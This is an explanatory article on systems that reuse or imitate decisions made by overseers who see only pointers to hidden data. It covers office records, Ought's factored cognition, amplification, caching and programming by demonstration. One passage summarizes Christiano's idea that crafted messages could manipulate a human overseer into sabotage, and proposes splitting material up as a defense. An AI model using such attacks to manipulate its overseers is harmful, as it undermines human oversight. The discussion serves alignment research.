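# Learning from Overseers Who Decide Without Seeing the Data

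## Deciding without seeing the data

Some systems learn from a person who chose an action without seeing all the data. They then repeat or imitate her choice on data she never saw. Such methods appear in office automation, machine learning and AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

A clerk in a housing office has to tidy a shared drive. She can see that each tenancy has a folder, with subfolders called Closed, Correspondence and Drafts, but the files appear only as numbered labels (#1, #2, #3). She writes a rule that moves everything in Closed to the archive, leaves Correspondence alone and deletes everything in Drafts. A script then applies the rule to thousands of files she hasn't opened.

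The clerk is the overseer, the person whose decisions a system records, reuses or learns to imitate. The folder tree is her context, everything she can see when she chooses an action. The text of the files is hidden content, and a label such as #1 is a pointer, which stands for a file without showing it. She may open a pointer, which is called a reveal. This adds the file's text to her context, so her next decision may depend on it. Her rule is a policy, which assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each context.

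She doesn't have to write the rule herself. Suppose she sorts two hundred files by hand while software logs what her screen showed and what she did at each step. This log is called a trace. A program could search the trace for a rule that explains her actions, as in programming by demonstration. Or a developer could use supervised learning to train a neural network to predict her action from her context. This is called behavioral cloning, and the resulting network is also a policy, though nobody wrote it down.

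### Why hide the data

The most obvious reason to decide without seeing the data is that there is too much of it to review. The US National Archives, which decides what federal agencies must preserve, faced the clerk's problem on a national scale. Government employees used to have to judge every email by its content, and many agencies told them to print messages and file the paper. The National Archives' *Guidance on a New Approach to Managing Email Records* (2013) offered an alternative called Capstone, which lets an agency decide whether to keep an email based on the account owner's job. Agencies send senior officials' email to the archive permanently and eventually delete the rest. According to a draft revision of the rules, *GRS 6.1, Email and Other Electronic Messages Managed Under a Capstone Approach* (2026), email from more than 19,500 positions is now classed as permanent. Agencies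 can delete email from other accounts after seven years, or after three for support and administrative jobs.

The size of the data matters just as much when the overseer has only a few minutes. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a survey of ways to build large computations out of short human tasks, gives the example of sorting a list with a million elements, which nobody could read in the time allowed. Pointers let workers handle such data without reading all of it. If one worker asks "What is [300] * [5019]?", the brackets turn the numbers into pointers, and the next worker sees "What is #1 * #2?". She can pass #2 to somebody else unread, or use a "view" command to see that it stands for 5019.

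Language models face a similar limit. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored a long prompt as a variable in a programming environment. They gave the model a reference to the variable and basic information such as the prompt's length and a short opening extract. The model then wrote code to search and split text that it had mostly not read. GPT-5 alone scored zero on questions about 6 to 11 million tokens of documents (a token is a word or part of one) because the documents did not fit in its input. When it had the reference and could call a smaller model to work on the pieces, it scored 91%.

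Hiding data also makes a decision reusable. If the clerk has not seen the text behind #1, it cannot have influenced her, so her action carries over to any other file behind the same label. Ought's taxonomy suggests caching such decisions, which means saving and replaying them. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of the argument. Write x for the whole situation, including the hidden parts, and Π(x) for the visible part. A rule that depends only on Π(x) must give the same answer in every situation with the same visible part. If that answer is right in one of them, and the right answer also depends only on Π(x), then it is right in all of them. The condition on the right answer is easy to overlook and causes a good deal of trouble. The guarantee also does not extend to contexts that never came up in training.

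Hiding information can help the learner as well as the overseer. Yang and colleagues trained small neural networks on the same worked arithmetic problems, showing one learner the entire trace so far and the other only the current subproblem. Both were nearly perfect on traces no longer than those in training. On traces 1.25 to 1.5 times the training limit, the learner with the restricted view got 99.3% of answers right, while the learner with the full view got 24.5%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to shortcuts. For example, a network that can see everything may copy an intermediate value that happened to equal the answer in training, and never learn the calculation. In this arithmetic, however, the visible part always determines the right answer, which the clerk can't count on.

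There is also data that the overseer should not read. The clerk's drive holds bank statements and medical letters that are none of her business. Similarly, the National Archives notes that federal email kept under Capstone typically arrives with access restrictions, mainly for privileged deliberations and personal privacy. Capstone's rule goes by job title, so an agency can sort such email without a stranger reading it, though privacy was not the motive for Capstone.

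Other data can mislead whoever reads it. In *Universality and security amplification*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a sequence of messages an "attack" if it makes a normally cooperative person stop cooperating. For example, a clever argument might convince someone to sabotage the project he is working on. Ten colleagues who think the same way would fall for the same argument, so adding readers doesn't protect against it. Christiano proposes breaking the material up until nobody has to look at a piece complex enough to contain an attack. Ought suggests something similar for data that would cause a person to "malfunction" if she looked at it whole.

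### Two standards of faithfulness

Suppose the script has handled a file the clerk never saw. Whether it did what she wanted depends on which of her choices we compare it with. Her uninformed choice is what she does without seeing the file's content, and her informed choice is what she would do after seeing it. The two can differ, so reuse may be faithful to only one of them.

File #4127 is the only signed copy of a repayment agreement, but a colleague saved it in a Drafts folder by mistake. The script deletes it. This matches the choice the clerk made without seeing the file, since her rule was to delete everything in Drafts. If she saw the signature, she would keep the file.

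If H stands for the overseer, her uninformed choice is H(Π(x)) and her informed choice is H(x). Replaying her action guarantees agreement with H(Π(x)) wherever the context is the same, but it matches H(x) only where seeing the content would not have changed her mind. Those cases cannot be identified from the context, since #4127 looks like every other draft in the folder tree.

The deletion is a silent misfire, meaning a reused or learned action that is wrong for the case but raises no error or warning. If the script had hit a locked file and stopped, someone would have investigated. Instead, it accurately reports a successful deletion, and people discover the loss only when someone needs the agreement, if they discover it at all.

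Capstone can fail in the same way. A junior employee's account may hold the only email that explains an important decision, and the agency can delete it on schedule with the rest. The 2013 guidance lists the choice of accounts as a risk, along with capturing personal mail and other messages that are not records. Agencies may mark single messages from ordinary accounts as permanent, and the National Archives expects them to remove spam and personal mail from senior officials' accounts before handing these over. But somebody, or some software, has to look at messages again to find the important one in an ordinary account.

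Still, the blind rule may well be better than the practice it replaced, even with some unnoticed errors. Under that practice, employees were supposed to make an informed choice about every message, but very little of the mail that mattered was reaching the archive. The National Archives' *White Paper on The Capstone Approach and Capstone GRS* (2015) reports that more than two decades of widespread email use had brought in no significant amount of electronically managed email by this traditional route.

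The reasons for hiding data affect whether to treat the informed choice as what the overseer really wanted. If the only concern is size, the informed choice is the natural benchmark, as with the signed agreement. If the data may be manipulative, the informed choice loses much of its authority. If #4127 is a forged letter from the head of the office ordering staff to wipe the archive, a clerk who reads the letter and believes it will do worse than one who never opened it.

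An uninformed choice can still be careful. The clerk knows that people misfile things. She could have opened a sample of drafts before writing the rule, or sent them all to a holding folder for a year. An overseer who knows her action will apply to thousands of unseen files has good reason to pick one that works tolerably well on nearly all of them, even if she would choose something bolder for a single file.

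The clerk's uninformed choice is also easier to check against than her informed one. A network trained on her trace might fail to match even her uninformed choice, for instance by learning a coincidental pattern in the files she sorted. A tester can catch that by showing her the same folder tree and asking what she would do. Checking against her informed choice requires revealing the file, which brings back the burden or risk that hiding it was supposed to avoid.

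### Amplification and factored cognition

In AI alignment, the idea grew out of a problem with supervision. Developers can train a system on human judgments only if humans can judge the task, and many important tasks are too large or difficult for any one person. Christiano (2016), in *Capability amplification*, proposed building a stronger policy by applying a weak one many times. In his example, a question-answering system cannot answer whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks it smaller questions, learns that a liter of water dissolves 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. The person and the system together form the amplified policy. An appendix to the essay already uses a form of pointer. The scheme writes each observation to an external memory and gives the agent in charge only its location.

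*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this into a training method called iterated amplification. A human expert splits a question into subquestions, a model answers them, and the expert combines the answers. Another network learns to imitate the expert through behavioral cloning. It then takes the expert's place in splitting further questions and combining the answers, and the model trains on the combined answers. As the model improves, it answers subquestions better, which improves the combined answers it trains on next.

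Some of the content may be hidden from the expert, for example when a question concerns a hundred-page design document. She can often split up the question after looking at small parts of the document, and the neural network that imitates her never sees all of it either. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of question-and-answer examples. However, a hand-coded algorithm stood in for the human expert in all five problems, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up real problems this way.

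Ought took on this question. Open Philanthropy describes it as a nonprofit founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, to use machine learning to help people think. Open Philanthropy funded the group, and Christiano made a separate grant. In its 2018 factored cognition project, Ought studied whether difficult thinking can be divided among many people who each have perhaps fifteen minutes and see only a small piece of the problem. Pointers let those people work on books and long lists. In an extreme version called meta-execution, even the people who decide what to do next see only fragments of the situation.

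### Deliberate hiding and ordinary ignorance

Everyone who makes a decision lacks some information, but deliberately hiding data leaves a record of what the person could see. When the clerk works from a screen of pointers, the trace shows that #4127 stayed closed while she wrote her rule. Anyone who wants to reuse her decision can look up what she had in front of her and find the other files that would have looked the same to her.

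Now suppose a second clerk sorts the same drive and can open every file. She reads some files and skips others, and she remembers a colleague saying that one of the tenancies is in dispute. The software logs only which files she moved and deleted. If she deletes a draft, she may have done it because it was in Drafts or because of something she read on page two. There was still a lot she didn't know, but there is no record of what, so no one can tell which other files her decision would also apply to.

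Memory can make the record unreliable even when the software hides the files properly, because a person who handles fifty cases in a row carries information from one to the next. Ought's preferred solution is to give successive steps to different workers, each of whom sees only the current workspace. This loses whatever understanding the previous worker had built up, apart from any notes she left. A clerk can also infer a good deal about unopened files from a folder name such as Eviction Appeals. Her action can still be reused safely if the folder's name counts as part of her context and the system repeats the action only where the name is the same.

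## Reusing a recorded decision for every hidden value

The simplest way to reuse a decision is to record it and look it up when the same situation comes back. In talks in spring 2018, Ought described software that would keep a table with one row for each context a worker had seen and the action she took. The software would check the table before showing anyone a context. If the context was there, the software would repeat the recorded action. Otherwise a worker would decide, and the software would add her decision as a new row. Programmers call this technique memoization, and each row is a cached decision.

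Most actions lead to further contexts. When a worker asks a sub-question, the software creates two: her own workspace with a reference to the sub-question added, and a new workspace for whoever answers it. The software looks these up too, so one match can lead to another, and a familiar task may run from start to finish without a person.

Because matching is exact, if the clerk's screen showed the full text of a letter, her decision would apply only to letters with identical text, and the table would be nearly useless. If the screen shows the pointer #1 instead, her decision applies to any letter in the same place in the folder tree, including letters not yet written. If she opens the pointer, only her later decisions are limited to identical text. Suppose she sees an unnamed file in Drafts, opens it, finds a signature and moves the file to Correspondence. The table gains a row for opening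 the file, which applies to every unnamed file in Drafts, and a row for moving it, which applies only where the text is the same.

Software that numbers pointers in order of creation may call a list #1 in one workspace and #873 in another, so the two contexts fail to match even though nothing important differs. To prevent this, the software can renumber the pointers in each workspace by order of appearance, so that the first is always #1. It has to do this before the worker sees the screen. If it renumbered them only when saving the row, she might guess from seeing #873 that the list came late in a long job, and the row would not show the number she saw.

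### Counting the length of a list

Ought illustrates the scheme with a worker who has to find the length of a list behind a pointer. A list here is a first element and a remainder, which is itself a list, so a list of three is one element followed by a list of two. The worker asks whether the list is empty and replies 0 if it is. Otherwise, she asks for the length of the remainder and adds one.

Suppose a machine answers the basic sub-questions: whether a list is empty, what its remainder is, and what one plus a number comes to. People then have only these decisions to make:

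| What the worker can see | What she does |
|---|---|
| The question "What is the length of list #1?" | Asks whether #1 is empty |
| The question, and the answer "Yes" | Replies 0 |
| The question, and the answer "No" | Asks for the remainder of #1 |
| All that, and the remainder, #2 | Asks for the length of #2 |
| All that, and the length of #2, which is #3 | Asks for 1 + #3 |
| All that, and the sum, #4 | Replies #4 |

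An empty list takes two actions and a non-empty list takes five. To measure a list of n elements, workers go through n non-empty lists, each shorter than the last, and then the empty list. That makes 5n + 2 actions, or 5,002 for a list of 1,000 elements. But only six of the decisions are distinct, since both cases start with the same check for emptiness. Once the software has recorded those six, it needs no further human decisions for this list or any other.

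A one-element list is enough to fill the table. Processing it without a cache would take seven actions. Only the second check for emptiness is a repeat, so workers supply the other six. The software can then measure a list of a million elements, even though no worker has ever handled a list that long.

The saving depends on hiding the numbers as well as the elements. In Ought's version, the worker receives the length of the remainder as a pointer, #3, and adds one to it without seeing its value. If the software displayed the number, one worker would see 998 and the next 999, and each would need a separate recorded decision. With the steps otherwise unchanged, a list of n elements would need 2n + 4 recorded decisions, or 2,004 for 1,000 elements. If the elements were visible too, no two workspaces would look alike, and the cache would save no decisions on the first run.

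Any other number that changes from one workspace to the next would also keep them from matching. Ought gives each workspace a budget for further work, and a worker who asks a sub-question decides how much of her budget it may use. If the screen shows the budget, the top workspace might have 10,000 steps left and the next one 9,995, so they don't match. Hiding the budget makes them match again, but then the worker can't ration it. A designer has to decide whether each item on the screen helps the worker enough to justify the extra rows.

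### Why the action carries over

A short proof shows when a replay is safe. Suppose a worker completes a task on data x, and let R be everything she saw during it: the question, answers such as "No", and the content of any pointer she opened. Let x′ be other data that would look the same as x in every part of R. If her actions depend only on her context, she would take the same actions on x′.

The proof is by induction on the steps of the task. At the start she sees only the question, which is the same for x and x′, so her first action is the same. Suppose the two runs have matched up to some step. If her action at that step shows her a new item, that item belongs to R, so it is the same in x′. Either way, her next context is the same in both runs, and so is her next action. The runs therefore match to the end. The software can read which pointers she opened from the record of the first run,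 so it doesn't have to predict them.

People are not perfectly consistent, so it also helps to state the condition in probabilities. It becomes P(a | c, h) = P(a | c), where a is the action, c is the context and h is the hidden content. The action is then independent of the hidden content given the context. The clerk may still act on clues in c, such as the folder name Eviction Appeals.

If chance does affect her choice, caching changes the overall results, even though the odds for any single file stay the same. Suppose the clerk would archive a certain kind of file seven times out of ten. If she decided separately on each of a thousand such files, she would archive about 700. If the software recorded one decision and reused it for every file, it would archive all of them or none.

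The proof covers only the worker's uninformed choice. In the list example, her informed choice would be the same, because the length of a list doesn't depend on what its elements are.

### Recording what a computation used

*Analysis and Caching of Dependencies* (Abadi, Lampson and Levy, 1996) describes a similar form of caching for programs. In its example, f(1, 2) = 7. If the computer got this result without reading the first argument, it can store f(n, 2) = 7 for every n and later answer f(2, 2) without running f.

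In larger programs, it is harder to tell what the computer used. Abadi and colleagues attached labels to the parts of an expression that travel with the values as the program runs. The labels still present in the result mark the parts that contributed to it. In "if true then y else z", the label on z doesn't reach the result, so the computer can replace z with a hole and store the rest as a pattern. Any expression that matches the pattern has the same result, whatever is in the hole. Abadi and colleagues proved this for the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that theorists use. They also proved that every finished computation has a smallest such pattern.

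They were thinking of Vesta, a system for assembling large programs, where a single compiler call could take a lot of computation. In one example, the system picks one of two compilers based on a source file's language. If someone later changes the other compiler, the stored result is still valid.

Nobody can attach such labels to a person's thoughts. If the clerk reads a letter and then archives it, the software has no way to detect whether the letter affected her decision. To be safe, it has to treat everything she saw as something she used, so after one needless look her decision can be reused only for that exact text. Abadi's scheme can identify afterwards what didn't matter, but with pointers somebody has to guess beforehand what the clerk won't need. Ought suggested that machine learning might eventually make that guess.

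Build systems, the tools that turn source code into finished programs, rely on records of this kind. *Build Systems à la Carte* (Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones, 2020) describes a record that contains the name of the file to build, a list of the files it depended on with a short fingerprint of each, and the result. If all the fingerprints still match, the system can reuse the result. Bazel, a build system from Google, shares its records across a team, so one programmer can download what another has compiled. Developers of language-model agents now reuse whole plans in a somewhat similar way.

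Some dependencies are discovered only during the work. For instance, a text file may list the documents that belong in a software release. The build system Shake reads the list and then adds each document on it to the record. If a programmer later adds a README to the list, Shake finds it and rebuilds the release. Similarly, a worker opens #1, finds #2 inside and opens that too.

Unlike a build system, which stores results, Ought's table stores actions. It records the worker's decision to ask "Is #1 empty?", and a machine answers the question afresh for each list. If the software stored the answer "No" instead, it would also give that answer for the empty list and never stop.

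Random variation causes trouble in build systems too. Mokhov and colleagues give the example of a profiling tool, which measures how a program runs and gets slightly different figures each time. A system saves a readable report based on the figures, files it under the original program, and later discards the figures to save space. When someone needs the figures again, the tool produces new ones, but the system fetches the old report. The two don't match, a problem programmers call a Frankenbuild. Cached human decisions could clash in the same way. Suppose one worker numbers the tenancies by street and another writes an index that relies on that numbering. If the software loses the first decision and asks somebody else, who numbers them by surname, the cached index will point to the wrong tenancies. To prevent this, the record for the index has to include the numbering it relied on.

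*Incremental Live Programming via Shortcut Memoization* (Kirisame, Porter and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the pointer scheme. It presents Chordata, an interpreter for environments that rerun a program at every keystroke. As Chordata runs a step, it marks the parts of the program's state that the step examines. It then writes a rule in which variables stand for everything else. For example, after running a program that flips each bit in a list on a list that begins 1, 0, Chordata has a rule for every list that begins that way.

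Chordata also joins consecutive steps into one, so a single rule may skip a long stretch of work. Kirisame and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof that adding joined rules never changes a program's result. On recordings of students solving simple programming problems, Chordata was 13.03 times as fast as an ordinary run and used 19.97 times as much memory. That much extra memory would be a serious drawback for some software, but it could be acceptable for a table of human decisions, since Ought expected a single action to take a person up to a few minutes. Human contexts are less certain to recur so often, because a worker can phrase the same sub-question in dozens of ways, while a programming language has a fixed set of basic steps.

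### Functions that cannot look at their data

The caching schemes above find out what a program ignored by watching it run. Wadler (1989), in *Theorems for free!*, showed that a function's type can settle the matter in advance. Take a function r that accepts a list of elements of any type at all and returns a list of the same type. Because r has to work for numbers, letters and everything else, it has no means of inspecting an element. It can reorder the elements, drop some or repeat some, but it can't treat a 5 differently from a 6. Wadler derived the following law for every function f:

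map f ∘ r = r ∘ map f

Here "map f" applies f to each element of a list, and ∘ means that the function on its right acts first. So changing the elements and then rearranging them gives the same result as rearranging them first. For example, if r reverses a list and f turns a letter into its ASCII code, both orders turn the list a, b, c into 99, 98, 97.

The law does not cover a function that looks at the elements, such as one that removes odd numbers. Wadler points out that this function works only on numbers and so has a different type. For such a function, the order of steps can change the result. Let f add one. Removing the odd numbers from 1, 2, 3 and then adding one gives 3, but adding one first gives 2, 3, 4, and removing the odd numbers then leaves 2 and 4.

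An overseer who sees only pointers is in the same position as r. Show her the list [#1, #2, #3], and suppose she returns [#3, #1]. Let f replace each pointer with its content, say #1 with x, #2 with y and #3 with z. Then

r([x, y, z]) = r(map f [#1, #2, #3]) = map f (r([#1, #2, #3])) = map f [#3, #1] = [z, x].

One demonstration therefore shows what she would do with any list of three elements. She may treat a list of four differently, because she can see how many pointers there are.

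The guarantee weakens if the clerk can tell whether two elements are the same. Wadler shows that once a language lets any function test any two values for equality, the law holds only when f maps different values to different results. The same problem arises with pointers if the software gives two copies of a letter the same label. The clerk sees [#1, #1], infers that one is a duplicate and deletes it. Her decision carries over to other pairs of identical letters, but applying it to two different letters would delete one that isn't a duplicate. The software can prevent this by treating the repeated label as part of the context, so that [#1, #1] never matches [#1, #2], or by giving each copy its own label, so that she never learns that they match.

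Sorting requires a little more access, because the elements have to be compared. Wadler's law then holds for any f that preserves the order the comparisons reveal. *A bargain for mergesorts* (2024) uses this kind of reasoning in proofs about mergesort, a common method that merges short sorted lists into longer ones. The proofs show that the output contains exactly the original elements and that the sort is stable, meaning that elements that compare as equal keep their original order.

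Limited access can also make a procedure easy to test. A comparator network is a fixed sequence of comparisons between positions in a list. Each comparator swaps the values at its two positions if they are in the wrong order, and the sequence stays the same whatever the values are. According to the 0-1 principle, which *New Bounds on Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) describes as a useful check, a comparator network is a sorting network if and only if it sorts every input made of 0s and 1s. *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) notes that such a network will also sort integers or any other values that have an order. Testing a network for ten items therefore requires 2^10 = 1,024 binary inputs, rather than all 3,628,800 arrangements of ten different numbers.

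The proof uses a version of Wadler's law. A comparator outputs the smaller of two values and the larger. If f never reverses the order of two values, applying f before the comparator gives the same result as applying it after, and the same is true of the whole network. Suppose the network fails on some input, so that a larger value v comes out ahead of a smaller one. Let f turn every value of at least v into 1 and every smaller value into 0. If we apply f to the original input and run the network again, a 1 comes out ahead of a 0, so the network also fails one of the 1,024 tests. A network that passes all of them therefore never fails on any input.

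This result goes further than the proof about replaying actions. The network's designer fixes every comparison without seeing the data, and she can verify with 1,024 tests that her choices are correct for all data. This is possible because a sorted list is defined only by order. No set of test files could verify the clerk's rule about drafts in the same way, since whether to keep a draft depends on its text.

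### Breaking the assumptions

Suppose a worker opens a list as part of one task and sees that it has three elements. A minute later she gets the question "What is the length of list #1?", recognizes the job and replies 3. The software records her reply against the question alone. From then on it gives every list a length of 3, and any calculation that uses those lengths goes wrong without an error message.

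Ought meant to rule this out by isolating the workspaces and giving each to a different person. Shared knowledge is less of a threat to the proof, but it can still produce a bad row. In one of Ought's examples, a worker summarizing a book opens a pointer and finds the line "Who is John Galt?" If she knows Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, she can write the summary without opening another page. Any colleague who knows the book might do the same, so her action does depend on the context. But if the next text is an essay that opens by quoting the novel, the cache will return a summary of the wrong work.

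Wording can reveal information that the software then ignores. Exact matching gives "What is the length of list #1?" and "What is the length of the empty list #1?" separate rows, but it also fails to connect the first question with "How long is list #1?" Ought considered software that would learn which questions probably mean the same thing. If it treated "empty" as an unimportant variation, it could reuse the reply 0 for the empty list on every list. File names pose the same risk. The clerk may delete a draft because its name ends in "old copy", and a system that strips out names before saving her decision will delete other drafts too.

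The worker may also see things that never enter the record. Perhaps the first few lines of a file pop up when the clerk rests her cursor on it, but the log lists only the files she opens. In the log, she appears to have deleted the draft unread. Mokhov and colleagues describe a similar gap in build systems, which may record a source file but not the compiler version. Bazel runs tasks in a closed environment to catch such omissions, though Mokhov and colleagues doubt that any such method can track everything down to the processor model. A person is even harder to isolate, because she can call a colleague and ask what is in the file.

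The overseer's own rules may change as well. Suppose Ought told its workers to count repeated elements only once. The six cached decisions would keep producing the old count until someone cleared them. Excel recalculates a cell when its formula changes, but in many build systems the programmer has to start a full rebuild by hand. A table of human decisions also needs a way to stop using outdated entries, such as including a version number for the workers' instructions in every context.

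Data can also change during the work. Suppose #1 stands for a live folder to which staff keep adding files. A worker asks whether it is empty and learns that it isn't. Someone then removes the last file, and her request for the remainder fails. That failure is visible, but a file that arrives halfway through may make the count wrong without causing an error.

Ought's main defense is to treat data as fixed, so that a change produces a new pointer and leaves the old one alone. It was willing to make an exception for sources such as Wikipedia, if they change slowly compared with the task. Conversations are harder, because every message changes the situation. One of Ought's proposals puts the transcript behind a pointer and reruns the computation after each message, reusing the parts that did not depend on the new text. Another uses a pointer that nobody can copy. Sending a message uses it up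 and returns a new one. This also prevents two workers from unknowingly answering the same user at the same time.

Finally, the pointer may stand for the wrong kind of thing. In some of Ought's examples, a word is a chain of letters, each with a pointer to the rest. Suppose someone wants to know how many words are on a list that contains only "tenancy", but passes along the word instead of the list by mistake. The word isn't empty and it has a remainder, so all six cached decisions apply, and the system returns 7 instead of 1. A worker who saw the word would probably notice the mistake, but the scheme is designed to hide it from her. A chain whose end leads back to its beginning is worse, because the software would count until its budget ran out while every step looked normal.

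Programming languages prevent many such mistakes by checking types. A pointer system could similarly display "list of words #1" instead of just #1. Mokhov and colleagues describe build systems in which the kind of name determines the kind of value, so that a file name always leads to text and a program name to a version number. The label reveals a little about the hidden content and reduces reuse somewhat, since the same six decisions now need separate rows for lists of words and lists of numbers. These drawbacks seem minor compared with getting an answer of 7.

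### Mosaic and Patchwork

Ought's taxonomy puts caching among the practical measures that reduce human work. Ought never presented it as a way to make its system more capable in principle. By July 2018, Ought had built two prototypes in which people could do such work. Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber made Mosaic, a web app for building trees of questions and answers with pointers. It had no automation and did not schedule work among several users. Ben Weinstein-Raun made Patchwork, a command-line program that Ought intended as the basis for a later version of Mosaic with multiple users and extensive automation.

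Ought had not run any serious experiments at that point and had only tried Mosaic informally, with one user at a time. Such trials can't show whether isolation works, because a person who builds the whole tree remembers what she saw in other parts of it. In hindsight, Ought thought it should already have run basic trials with several people. It planned some for the next two months, with about five participants and a manager to hand out the tasks. It planned to run more extensive experiments once it had a web app that could reuse cached decisions.

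The reduction from 5,002 decisions to six comes from a worked example, using a task that any programmer could automate in a few lines of code. Ought had no measurements of how often contexts recur when people discuss a contract or a medical question. It expected caching to help most where many contexts are simple, as when workers apply the same operation to each item on a list.

Even a high rate of reuse may leave too much for people to do. Some of Ought's proposed methods break a problem into exponentially many steps, for instance by examining every possible phrase in a paragraph. If a task takes a billion actions and the software handles 90% of them, people must still take the other hundred million. Ought concluded that it would have to automate whole branches of the tree of steps, and that the software would have to imitate workers in contexts that had not come up before, or abstain where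 it could not predict their actions well.

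## Inferring a program from demonstrations

A cached decision is useful only when exactly the same context comes back. In programming by demonstration, software searches for a general program that explains a user's recorded actions and can also act in contexts the user has never seen. But many programs may explain the same few actions and still do different things with new data.

Ordinary macro recorders avoid this problem because they don't generalize; they only play back the keystrokes and clicks they recorded. Cypher's *Eager* describes two such products for early Macintosh computers, Tempo and QuicKeys2. They recorded a click on an icon only as a position on the screen, so the macro failed once somebody moved the icon. They also missed obvious patterns. If a user selects "William" in "Dear William" and then "Mrs. Julie Kincaid" in "Dear Mrs. Julie Kincaid", a person can tell that she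 wants whatever follows "Dear", but a macro can't select "Ms. Atkins" in the next letter.

### The data description problem

The clerk opens a folder and clicks the third file, which is named "Rent review" and is also the newest. She may have chosen it for its position, its name or its date. Her click doesn't show which, and in the next folder the third file, the file named "Rent review" and the newest file may all be different. Researchers call the problem of inferring which description she meant the data description problem.

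Cypher's own program, Eager, from the early 1990s, dealt with it by waiting for a second example. Eager ran in the background and compared each new action with earlier ones. When it found two similar actions, it treated them as the start of two rounds of a loop and checked whether the actions after them also matched. Two actions matched if they were of the same type and their objects formed a pattern, such as Tuesday and Wednesday or button 6 and button 7.

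In one of Cypher's examples, a user copies the subjects "Trial info" and "Some more good ideas" from two messages. The first selection covers words 2 to 3 of its line, and the second covers words 2 to 5. HyperCard, the application that held the messages, also gave Eager the number of words in each line, three and five. Eager could therefore describe both selections as everything from the second word to the last.

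When several descriptions fit, Eager chose among them using an order of preference set by the application's developer. For HyperCard's cards, it looked for a pattern in the card numbers before trying the names. Because this order could be wrong for a particular user, Eager highlighted in green the item it expected her to choose next, and revised its program if she chose something else. She never had to read an abstract rule such as "select button i". But the highlighting couldn't show where the loop would end. A user might watch such a program correctly predict every deletion in one folder without realizing that it would then delete everything else on the disk. To guard against this, Eager stopped at the end of the first group of objects.

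Metamouse, a system for automating a simple drawing program, had a much narrower set of descriptions. As Maulsby and Witten explain in *An Instructible Agent for Programming by Demonstration*, it recorded where an object moved and what the object touched, but not how objects lined up or how far apart they were. To space boxes evenly, a user had to draw a line as long as the gap and move each box up against the line. Metamouse marked the contacts it rated as important with black tacks and the others with white ones, and the user could click a tack to change its color. If it found no useful contact, it asked the user about the position, for example whether a line should always start in the same place.

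Maulsby and Witten point out that recording only part of the state is already a form of generalization. Metamouse could never conclude by accident that a user was choosing boxes by their distance from one another, because it did not record those distances. But the user could still see them and act for reasons that the software could not represent. All seven people in a study puzzled over how to teach Metamouse to sort boxes by height. They thought they had to express height in terms of touch, which they believed was impossible. The manual's solution was to sweep a horizontal line up the page, so that it met the tops of the boxes in order. A pointer interface avoids this mismatch between what the user sees and what the software records, because the person cannot see the data that the record omits.

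### Version spaces

Eager settled on one description at a time. Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, in *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra*, describe SMARTedit, a text editor that instead keeps every program consistent with what the user has done so far, a set called a version space. In the dissertation *Programming by demonstration*, Lau traces the idea to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who used it for learning yes-or-no classifications. SMARTedit extends it to functions that turn one state of the editor (the text and cursor position) into another.

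Let H be the set of all programs that SMARTedit's language can express, and suppose example i changes the editor from state sᵢ to state tᵢ. After n examples, the version space is

Vₙ = {p ∈ H : p(sᵢ) = tᵢ for every i ≤ n}.

The version space after n examples is the intersection of the previous version space with the set of programs that fit example n, so a new example can only shrink it. In the letters, selecting "William" fits "the word after Dear", "the last word on the line", "everything after Dear" and "everything from the second word on". Selecting "Mrs. Julie Kincaid" rules out the first two, because the selection is longer than one word.

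When SMARTedit acts on new text, it takes a weighted vote. It runs each remaining program and adds up the weights of those that produce the same result. Both surviving descriptions select "Ms. Atkins" in "Dear Ms. Atkins", so the software can get this letter right without determining which one the user meant. They would give different results for a letter that began "Hello Ms. Atkins".

A version space can be enormous, so Lau and colleagues build it out of smaller ones. If ten descriptions fit the place where the user put her cursor and six fit the text she then deleted, there are 60 possible two-step programs. But if any description of the place can go with any description of the text, the software needs to store only the 16 descriptions. In tests, SMARTedit learned correct procedures from as few as one or two examples.

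SMARTedit coped badly with mistakes. Lau (2008), in *Why PBD Systems Fail*, looks back on SMARTedit and two later programming-by-demonstration (PBD) systems. If a user made a mistake in one example, or wanted something that SMARTedit's language couldn't express, no program fitted all her examples, so the version space was empty. SMARTedit then made no predictions, and she had to start over. Lau thought this would justifiably confuse users, but at least they could tell that something had gone wrong.

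### A table with the amounts masked

Suppose the clerk gets lists of four invoices and has to pick one from each for her manager to look at. On the first list, she clicks the third row, which is the only overdue invoice and also the largest. On the second list, the overdue invoice is in the first row. It is again the largest, and she clicks it. The third list has an overdue invoice for £20 in row 2 and an invoice for £9,000, not yet due, in row 4. Three simple rules would pick these rows:

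| Rule | First list | Second list | Third list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The third row | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The overdue invoice | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| The largest amount | 3 | 1 | 4 |

If the clerk could see the amounts, two rules still fit her first two clicks. They give different results for the third list, so the software has to guess or ask her for another example.

If the software masked the amounts, she couldn't be choosing the largest one, so the software could rule that out before she clicked anything. Her second click would rule out "the third row", leaving only "the overdue invoice". After those two examples, the software could handle the third list on its own.

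Masking helps more when there are more columns. Suppose the lists also contain 20 columns of figures irrelevant to her choice, and the largest figure in each is equally likely to be in any of the four rows. After one click, an average of five rules of the form "the largest value in this column" fit by chance (20 × 1/4). After two clicks the average is 1.25, and after three it is about 0.3. If she can't see those columns, the software can discard all 20 rules from the start.

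The mask has to hide the amounts completely, though. If the software sorts each list by amount and the clerk knows this, she can pick the largest invoice by clicking the top row. The software would then learn to pick the top row, which fails once someone sorts a list by date.

Masking causes mistakes if the clerk would have cared about the amount. Suppose she would have shown her manager the £9,000 invoice if she had seen the figures. With the amounts hidden, she looks for the next best sign of trouble and clicks the overdue invoice, which is for £20. The software learns to copy that choice, so it discards the rule that matches her informed choice and sends the manager the £20 invoice.

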